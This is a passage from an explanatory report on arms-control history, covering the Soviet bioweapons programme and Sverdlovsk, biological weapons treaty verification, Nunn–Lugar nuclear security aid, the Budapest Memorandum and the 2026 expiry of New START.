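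The United States announced the end of its own programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, before the convention took effect, so American compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. Until mid-1971, however, US agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence a false story that the American programme continued in secret. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision.

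He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the military's General Staff, and the commission that ran the arms industry. Zilinskas adds that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and that some leading scientists promised new weapons to get genetic engineering established in the country, a motive that had little to do with military need.

Much of the work took place in a new organisation called Biopreparat, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes as "an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical complex". The programme had 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made decisions about the weapons. Foreign governments learned the full extent of the programme only when senior scientists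 defected in 1989 and 1992.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and local newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians gave American scientists a detailed version of this explanation, reporting 96 cases, 79 from eating infected meat and 17 through the skin, with 64 deaths.

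Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues tested that account in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), after Russia let them visit the city in 1992 and 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The researchers reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled to compensate families, interviews with relatives and survivors, gravestones, and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

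They then worked out where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from the military facility to the city's southern edge, and three more lived in it. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere, but their relatives and friends said they had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely during the rest of the month.

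The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility on 2 April, since bad meat would not have produced this pattern. The death toll is less certain because it depends on an official list and the surviving records. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of such accidents, cites witnesses who put it at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand.

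### Why the programme stayed hidden

American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident early but could not prove it. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the case through declassified documents. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident in October 1979. Analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They also learned that the defence minister had visited. By 1980 the CIA considered the evidence of a weapons accident compelling, though circumstantial.

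The case looked weaker outside the government. Foreigners could not enter Sverdlovsk, and most of the agencies' medical information came second-hand. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the study, to review the evidence, and he doubted it. An American academic who lived in the city that April noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and scientists were warier of this claim because that one had failed. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

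A laboratory may legally keep anthrax for defensive research, so even proof of a leak would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The 1994 study did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing. Better evidence of its work came from insiders such as Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

Inside the country, the programme's managers had little to fear from exposure. The security service could take a hospital's files, and doctors had no safe way to object. Newspapers printed the official explanation, and Russian journalists began to challenge it publicly only in 1990, after censorship had loosened. Judges answered to the Communist Party, so bereaved families could not expect a court to order the army to open its records or pay damages. The families gained a right to compensation in 1992, after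 the Soviet Union had collapsed, but Wampler and Blanton report that survivors apparently never received the larger pensions the new government had promised.

The same secrecy weakened the leadership's control of the programme. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's first president, was Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He later said that after the outbreak he went to the head of the KGB, who telephoned the defence minister and told him to scrap the facilities. According to Yeltsin, the military moved the work to another region instead. Yeltsin had an interest in distancing himself from the affair, but his account fits Leitenberg's finding that Soviet officers habitually lied to the country's own leaders.

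Open societies also hide such work, though less reliably. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret US biodefence projects, which some experts thought violated the convention. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, notes that the United States had reportedly left the projects out of its annual declarations. The Defense Department had to defend them in public, whereas Soviet officials stuck to the meat story for over a decade.

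### Admission and the trilateral inspections

A Soviet laboratory director defected in October 1989 and gave Britain and the United States the inside evidence they had lacked. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister privately, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, rather than complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. He was losing control of the Soviet Union and depended increasingly on hardliners.

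Yeltsin, by contrast, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and in April he outlawed any such programme by decree. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia also sent the UN a declaration of past activities and, according to a 1992 meeting note in the Meselson Archive (2025), admitted the Soviet violation in it.

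More defectors reported that work was continuing, and in September 1992 Britain and the United States obtained a joint statement from Russia. The text, in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, with sampling, interviews and video recording. It also provided for comparable Russian visits to American and British sites later. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups to address visits. Leitenberg describes this as a Russian commitment to open the military laboratories, which goes beyond the text.

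A minister reported in Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, that experts had visited five non-military sites in Russia between November 1992 and January 1994. A later answer in Hansard gives four facilities and slightly different dates. The talks on military sites made no progress and ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling and Yeltsin for losing interest. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but he left these officers, who had the most to hide, in their posts and in control of the buildings.

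American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. This funding secured more access than the agreement did, and gave some assurance about what the staff were doing. The defence ministry's three main laboratories did not accept money on these terms and were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence when, or whether, the offensive work ended.

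### The protocol that failed in 2001

From the mid-1990s the parties negotiated a legally binding protocol to add the compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspicious sites that the convention lacked. The chairman put forward a compromise text in 2001. That summer the United States rejected it and refused to continue negotiating.

The chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the approach used for other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). He argued that the protocol would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Washington also did not want international scrutiny of its own biodefence sites. The disclosures in the *New York Times* a few weeks later made that motive look more plausible. Rissanen notes that China,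 Iran, Pakistan and others had also resisted moving to the compromise text, and did not call for the talks to resume until Washington had rejected it.

That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not change American policy. President George W. Bush proposed national criminal laws, codes of conduct for scientists and investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which did little to replace routine checks on governments. At the parties' review conference that winter, less than two hours before the end, the US delegation demanded that the parties formally end the protocol talks in exchange for annual meetings. The conference broke up without a result, although its president said that the final declaration had been 95% ready.

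### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a fuller arrangement than the biological treaty. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check declared stocks, monitor their destruction and visit civilian chemical plants. Tuzmukhamedov observes that the whole biological treaty is barely half as long as a single article of the chemical one.

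The biological treaty had no permanent staff until its parties agreed in 2006 to create an Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and handles paperwork. As of the mid-2020s, the unit has about four employees, and the treaty costs its members around $2m a year, including meetings. The OPCW has about 500 employees and an annual budget of roughly €80m.

The gap somewhat overstates the difference in effort, because much of the OPCW's early work was supervising the destruction of large declared stockpiles, and no such stockpiles exist under the biological treaty. A bigger budget alone would not turn the support unit into an inspectorate, because it has no legal right to enter a laboratory. An inspectorate also needs money to use its legal powers. In 2001 the OPCW ran short and had to cut its inspections.

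### Whether biology can be verified

Mahley's objection has merit. Whether work violates the treaty depends on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. The same organisms and equipment can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme, and biological work leaves nothing as conspicuous as a missile silo. A government with some notice could clear away the evidence, and a clean report would then give other countries false confidence. Honest companies would bear the cost of visits and risk exposing their trade secrets.

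Supporters of inspections reply that inspections can be useful without catching every violation. Suppose, for illustration, that a visit or a discrepancy in the records has only a 2% chance per year of exposing an illicit site. A programme with one site would then run an 18% risk of discovery over ten years. One with forty sites, about the size of the Soviet programme, would run a 55% risk in a single year (1 − 0.98^40). This calculation assumes that the sites' chances of exposure are independent, which overstates the risk of discovery, because a government that fools inspectors once has probably learned how to do it again. Still, partial transparency would put pressure on governments to keep illegal programmes small, which would make them less useful for fighting a war.

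Binding declarations would also make a violation easier to prove. At present an accuser has to show that a laboratory has a hostile purpose. If governments had to declare certain kinds of facility, an undeclared one would be a breach whatever its staff were doing, and a defector or a satellite image could reveal it.

Neither argument applies well to a small, well-hidden laboratory, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Exposure also deters cheating only if somebody then punishes it. Britain and the United States had convincing evidence by 1990, but the programme continued through two years of private protests. They had other matters to settle with Gorbachev, including German reunification, and no neutral body had published a finding that would have been awkward to ignore. An inspectorate could have supplied such a finding, but other governments would still have had to act on it.

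### The talks in 2026

The parties reopened the question of verification in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance, national laws and assistance to poorer countries. It has been drafting plans for two new bodies, one to review developments in science and the other to promote cooperation on peaceful uses of biology. It works by consensus, so any delegation can block an agreement. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had recently raised objections. It also reports that the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

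The August 2026 session began badly, as delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted informally, but it improved. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). However, all agreement is provisional until the whole text is settled, and delegates still disagree about issues including how far the new arrangements should depend on consensus. On verification, they were mostly settling which subjects future discussions might cover, and inspections are still a long way off.

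The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was still optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have started asking whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

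## Securing nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union dissolved

The Soviet government used secrecy to protect its nuclear arsenal as well as to hide its biological weapons. When the state collapsed in December 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear weapons with soldiers and technicians who were no longer sure whether they would be paid, whose orders to follow or which country they served. The US Congress responded by funding work to secure and dismantle the weapons.

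### How the Soviet Union guarded its weapons and materials

In the late 1990s Russia had about 150 tonnes of plutonium and 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), the materials used to make nuclear bombs, according to the National Academies' *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia*, a review of American efforts to protect them. About half was in weapons. The rest was at factories and institutes around the country, some of it as scrap or in solution.

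Soviet nuclear security relied mainly on people. Nuclear workers were well paid and respected, and the KGB watched them, as it did the rest of the population. Large guard forces controlled travel into and out of the closed cities where much of the work took place. Record-keeping was much weaker. Most facilities kept handwritten accounts, and some reportedly kept material off the books so they could always meet their production quotas. In one case, staff had recorded highly enriched uranium as low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb.

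These priorities suited the threat officials had in mind. A US government overview from November 1994, released in The Black Vault's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020), describes a system built to isolate materials and specialists and to keep out foreign spies and saboteurs. Theft by insiders was a lesser worry. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that a closed society could manage with lower security at the edge of its nuclear sites, because hardly anyone could meet a foreign buyer or leave the country without the KGB finding out. This protection depended on the police state and would disappear with it.

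### What failed in 1991

The first problem was deciding who owned the weapons, which were spread over hundreds of sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has no rule on who inherits an arsenal. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear power, while Ukraine claimed to own the weapons on its soil. Commanders in Moscow kept the launch codes, so the other three governments could not readily fire the long-range missiles. But those governments controlled the territory around the missiles and could delay or refuse their removal.

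Russia's nuclear institutes then struggled to pay their staff. In the early 1990s the atomic energy ministry told them to start supporting themselves, and private security firms hired away many of their guards. The financial crisis of 1998 made this worse. Workers in the closed city of Snezhinsk went on strike over late pay, and the National Academies' committee heard of guards who had no winter uniforms and left their posts to look for food. The US Department of Energy spent about $600,000 on emergency help for the guards that winter.

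Because inventories were poor, managers often could not tell whether anything was missing. In 1997 US intelligence agencies warned that "the Russians may not know where all their material is located".

### Documented thefts

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Fissile Material Trafficking in the Newly Independent States (NIS) 1991-2001* (2001) lists 13 confirmed cases in which someone stole or diverted more than a minuscule quantity of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. The nine largest are below. Percentages are the share of uranium-235, which is about 90% in weapons-grade uranium.

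| Date of theft | Material | Known or likely source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 1992 | 1.5 kg of 90% HEU | Luch research institute, Podolsk | Police seizure, October 1992 |
| July 1993 | 1.8 kg of 36% HEU | Naval base, Andreeva Guba | Arrests the same day |
| November 1993 | 4.5 kg of 20% HEU | Sevmorput naval shipyard | Recovery in June 1994 |
| Unknown | 3.05 kg of 90% HEU | Probably the Elektrostal fuel plant | Arrests in March 1994 |
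| May 1994 | 1.7 kg of HEU | Elektrostal fuel plant | Arrests in Moscow, June 1995 |
| Unknown | 363 g of plutonium | Probably an institute in Obninsk | Police seizure in Munich, August 1994 |
| Unknown | 2.7 kg of 87.7% HEU | Probably an institute in Obninsk | Police seizure in Prague, December 1994 |
| Unknown | About 2 kg of 90% HEU | Vekua Institute, Sukhumi, Georgia | Still missing in 2001 |
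| Unknown | 920 g of 30% HEU | Unknown | Police seizure in Batumi, Georgia, April 2000 |

The 13 cases together involved about 18 kg of HEU, much of it below weapons grade, and less than 0.4 kg of plutonium. No single theft supplied enough for a bomb. A foiled attempt in Russia's Chelyabinsk region, which the security service reported in December 1998, involved 18.5 kg of HEU, as much as all the successful thefts combined.

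The losses may have been much greater than the known cases indicate. Many of these cases came to light through tip-offs, undercover police or luck, and the list describes only one loss discovered by an inventory check. That loss was at Sukhumi, where war had closed the institute in 1992. Russian inspectors who reached it in December 1997 found the buildings abandoned and the uranium gone.

Ten of the 13 cases had surfaced by June 1995, before American help could have made much difference. The United States had spent only $6.4m on protecting Russian nuclear material by the end of fiscal year 1994. Only three cases surfaced later, perhaps because would-be thieves realised that the buyers were often policemen, or because thieves became harder to catch.

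### The Nunn–Lugar law

The U.S. Congress named three dangers in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991): that the successor states would divide the weapons in an unsafe way, that someone would steal, sell or use one, and that weapons or expertise would leak abroad. Part of the act, known as the Nunn–Lugar law after the senators who proposed it, allowed the president to move up to $400m from the existing defence budget to help transport, store and destroy the weapons. He first had to certify that a recipient was committed to six conditions, including spending its own money on the work, letting Americans verify the destruction, and respecting human rights.

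Opponents called this funding foreign aid and argued that it would let Moscow spend its own money on new weapons. The objection had merit wherever Russia would have paid for the work anyway, but it was weaker given that the government could not reliably pay its guards.

At first, reaching agreement was a bigger difficulty than finding money. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, testimony from the congressional audit office in July 1992, found no shortage of funds, though officials had not yet assigned most of the $400m to specific projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* explains that several American agencies had to agree on policy, and that each recipient had to sign an agreement on customs and the legal status of American staff before any money could be spent on its territory. Secrecy and mistrust slowed the talks.

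### What the money bought

The programme paid for safer railway wagons, armoured blankets to protect warheads on the move, and better fences and alarms at storage sites. The railway work went fairly smoothly, but the storage sites took much longer because the Russian defence ministry would not say how many needed work or let Americans inside. The United States bought 123 km of fencing, which the ministry promised to install itself, but it made little progress. Agreements in February 2003 gave American staff some access, and in 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work. The two countries finished the planned upgrades at the end of 2008, seventeen years after the Soviet collapse.

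The Department of Energy ran a parallel effort to secure plutonium and uranium outside weapons, and American spending on it reached $149m in 1998. In Project Sapphire, in November 1994, an American team flew about 600 kg of HEU from a factory in Kazakhstan to Tennessee with the Kazakh government's agreement. That amount was over thirty times the total in the 13 theft cases. The United States also bought 500 tonnes of Russian HEU, diluted to make reactor fuel. According to Russia Matters, this fuel supplied about 10% of American electricity for years.

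Weapons scientists received research grants and help finding civilian work so that they would be less tempted to sell what they knew. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that manages much of the programme, says it provided civilian employment for over 22,000 of them. No one knows how many would otherwise have worked for a foreign weapons programme.

By 2012 Congress had authorised about $8.8bn for the Pentagon's programme, and total appropriations across three departments exceeded $13bn. Both sums also covered work on chemical and biological weapons. Some of the money was wasted. The United States spent nearly $100m on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel, but in 2002 Russia disclosed that it had none left to process, having used much of it to launch space rockets.

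The best-known measure of success is the number of warheads deactivated. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 of an original 13,300 warheads as deactivated, which is 82% of the number targeted for 2018. A warhead counts as deactivated when the missile that carried it is destroyed, whatever happens to the warhead itself. American staff could not fully trace the nuclear material either. A storage facility that the United States had paid for at Mayak, in the Urals, began accepting plutonium and uranium in 2006 without an agreement that would have let American staff confirm that the material came from weapons. Arms treaties also required Russia to retire many of the missiles, so the total may include some that Russia would have destroyed without the programme's support.

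### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

In 1992 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to send all their warheads to Russia. Kazakhstan had done so by 1995 and Belarus by the end of 1996. Ukraine was the hardest case because it had the most weapons. About 2,500 short-range warheads left Ukraine in 1991–92, but some 1,900 long-range ones remained when the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents reached a deal in January 1994, according to *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex*.

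Ukraine wanted payment for the uranium in the warheads, help paying to dismantle missiles, and a guarantee of its security. Russia supplied reactor fuel as payment for the uranium, and the United States paid for the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers. RFE/RL's *Inside The Program To Dismantle Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons* puts the compensation and other help from both countries at $1bn. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* explains that the United States and Britain would offer only security "assurances", because a "guarantee" implied that they would fight.

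Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. In the text, which appears in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), the other three governments undertook to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from the threat or use of force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
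- refrain from using economic coercion to gain advantages over it;
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies.

All four also agreed to consult if a question arose about these commitments. In the other five clauses they only "reaffirm" commitments, several of which they already had under the UN Charter and other agreements. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and names no one to judge whether one has occurred. Its clause on the Security Council does not cover an invasion with conventional weapons, and Russia has a veto on the Council anyway. The memorandum took effect on signature, and lawyers disagree about how far it is binding in its own right. But an unprovoked invasion violates the UN Charter anyway,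 so the memorandum's own legal status matters less.

The disarmament went to plan. The last warheads reached Russia on 1 June 1996, and Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* reports that the last missiles, bombers and silos in Ukraine were gone by 2001. Russia broke its promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops to fight, which they had never promised to do.

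A commentary carried by Middle East Transparent in mid-2022 argued that the war had damaged future efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That seems likely, because any government asked to disarm in return for similar assurances can now cite Ukraine as a reason to refuse. But Ukraine would not necessarily have been safer if it had kept the weapons it inherited. It lacked the launch codes, the warheads were deteriorating, and keeping them would have meant losing aid and its good standing with the West. Still, the invasions show that a promise signed by one president may mean little to the next. According to a former Georgian foreign minister's memoirs, cited by RFE/RL, Georgia's president Eduard Shevardnadze suggested at the time that Ukraine keep a single missile, because nobody knew who would follow Yeltsin.

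### The end of cooperation with Russia

In October 2012 Russia said it would not renew the agreement that covered the Pentagon's work there. A narrower agreement replaced it in June 2013 and ended projects with the Russian defence ministry (Arms Control Association, *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*, 2015). The agency's count of deactivated warheads has stayed at 7,616 since May 2013. Work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was due to continue, much of it until 2018. But in December 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, Russian officials told their American counterparts that most of it would stop. The same month, Congress withheld the $92.3m the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia. Bunn told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders, for political reasons, could no longer present their country as too weak to manage its own material.

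Rosatom denied that cooperation was over and said it would resume work on equal terms. Some cooperation continued, including the return of Russian-made HEU from other countries. But in October 2016, Russia suspended a nuclear research agreement and ended joint work on converting its research reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

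By then most of the planned equipment was in place. The Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* judged Russian nuclear security "dramatically better" than in the 1990s, though with weaknesses that thieves could still exploit. Upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished, and Russia said it would pay for the remaining work itself. Since American staff left, outsiders have had little means of checking whether it did so, or whether it has maintained the alarms and inventories already in place.

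### Whether outside help can replace a failing state

One reading of this history is that foreign money and expertise can substitute for a working state. Americans paid for food, fences, computers and salaries that Russia could not afford, and three new countries with little money gave up every warhead they had inherited. Of the seven preconditions, the programme supplied capacity, and better inventories gave managers information they had lacked even in Soviet times.

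But American help came late. The Soviet and then Russian military moved the short-range warheads out of Ukraine in 1991–92, when the United States had spent almost none of the $400m. These weapons were smaller and easier to steal than long-range missiles, so removing them was one of the most urgent tasks, and it depended on an army that still followed orders. Known thefts had also peaked before much American equipment arrived.

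The other reading is that the programme worked only because it had a successor government, a cooperative military and continued funding from Congress. There is good evidence that it needed a successor government. Project Sapphire was possible because Kazakhstan had a government that could decide to give up the uranium. Sukhumi was in a breakaway region at war, where no settled authority could protect the material or let anyone else remove it. The comparison is imperfect because no American programme tried to secure Sukhumi in time, but it is hard to see whom such a programme could have worked with.

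The Russian military cooperated less than this reading suggests. It transported warheads reliably but kept Americans out of its storage sites for over a decade. The United States could have withheld money, as donors did to make Russia meet its obligations under the ozone treaty, but that would have left warheads less secure. Congress faced the same problem with a plant for destroying Russian chemical weapons. It attached conditions to the plant's funding, then repeatedly let the president waive them so construction could continue.

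Congress funded the Pentagon programme fairly steadily. The House of Representatives tried to cut it several times, including to $200m for 1996, but Congress as a whole never authorised less than $300m a year between 1992 and 2012. The steady funding mattered most for the storage sites, because a programme limited to the first emergency would have ended long before Russia opened them.

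## Limits on US and Russian nuclear arsenals, up to their expiry in 2026

Arms treaties obliged Russia to retire many of the missiles that American money helped to destroy in the 1990s. The last of these treaties, New START, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that Russia and the United States kept ready for use. Unlike the ban on biological weapons, it let each side inspect the other's bases, and it gave each a detailed account of the other's forces. It still expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

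### How a treaty binds without a court

No court can force a nuclear-armed state to scrap its missiles, so an arms treaty lasts only while each government would rather keep it than see the other abandon it. Under the treaty, each side saves the cost of matching the other's weapons and has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Either side might gain more by cheating in secret while the other kept to the limits. The main deterrent to cheating is the risk that the other side will find out and stop complying too.

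Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 units a year to each side, an open arms race 1 unit, and undetected cheating 5 units to the cheater. If the treaty has ten years left, honest compliance is worth 30. A government caught cheating after one year gets only 14 (5, then nine years of an arms race at 1). If it hides the cheating for six years, it gets 34, more than it would by complying. The break-even point is five years, or half the time remaining. Verification deters cheating by making detection faster than that. These numbers are invented, but they show why an expiry date weakens a treaty. With two years left, a violation that stays hidden for just over a year is worthwhile, unless both governments expect a new treaty to follow.

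New START allowed either party to leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests" (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). Governments might not sign a treaty without such a clause, and leaving is also their main way to punish a party that cheats. They do not always leave after threatening to. The Soviet Union had warned that it might leave START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty, if the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States abandoned that treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START I and negotiated further cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

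### What New START limited

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. Each country had seven years to bring its strategic (long-range) forces within three limits:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly load. Both governments announced that they had met all three limits by the February 2018 deadline.

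New START counted the warheads actually mounted on missiles, whereas START I had assumed a set number for each missile. The newer treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count. Each bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons, so 50 bombers with room for 800 to 1,000 used up only 50 of the 1,550 warheads allowed.

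New START did not limit warheads in storage or short-range (tactical) weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. It also left out some new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

### How each side checked the other

Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone. New START forbade the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and required them to share information that satellites could not supply. Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads it had deployed and how many were at each missile and submarine base. Every missile had its own identifying mark. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. The United States notified Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than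 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2012 the two sides had exchanged over 2,300 such notifications, the State Department reported in its *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed weapons. At the bases with deployed weapons, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but not their number. Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year.

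Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, a year's ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be under 10%. Inspections could therefore expose large-scale cheating fairly quickly but might miss a few extra warheads, though these would matter much less.

### How the treaty came apart

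In 2020 the two governments suspended inspections because of COVID-19, and they never resumed them. Two days before the treaty was due to expire in February 2021, the governments agreed to extend it by five years, the maximum it allowed.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia still exchanged data that spring but refused to let inspectors return. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the West was openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* adds that he demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms talks include Britain and France.

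The treaty provided for withdrawal but not suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to respect the numerical limits. In response, the United States withheld its own data and notifications and suspended Russian inspections. The U.S. State Department (2023) described these steps as reversible and said that the United States would also keep to the limits. Neither country now had much means under the treaty of checking the other's compliance.

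As a result, the U.S. State Department could not certify in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads in 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. It added that some uncertainty would have remained even with full inspections.

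### What each side has done since

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as" the United States did.

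The United States made no matching promise. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, but the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). When a journalist asked Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, whether the two governments had a "gentlemen's agreement", he said he knew of none (*State Department Official*). The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021.

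American officials objected to keeping the old limits mainly because they did not cover Russia's tactical weapons or any of China's weapons. DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, also noted that the treaty's only permitted extension had already been used. China had over 600 warheads in 2026, up from between 100 and 200 in 2006, according to SIPRI figures in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). The Pentagon has estimated that China may have over 1,000 by 2030. China has refused to join disarmament talks at this stage, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. Its refusal is understandable, since it has less than a sixth as many warheads as either of them. But an American planner who has to deter both Russia and China has less reason to accept a limit that binds Russia but not China.

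Talks had not begun by late November 2026. In September Peskov said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Three weeks later Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told reporters that Russia saw no basis for a dialogue (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and did not mention a treaty (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ryabkov called their declaration a possible starting point. However, he again saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China (Interfax, *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*).

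Lavrov's conditional promise is the clearest public commitment to restraint since February. Neither government has a treaty right to check whether the other is still within the old limits.

### Why leaving is easier than renewing

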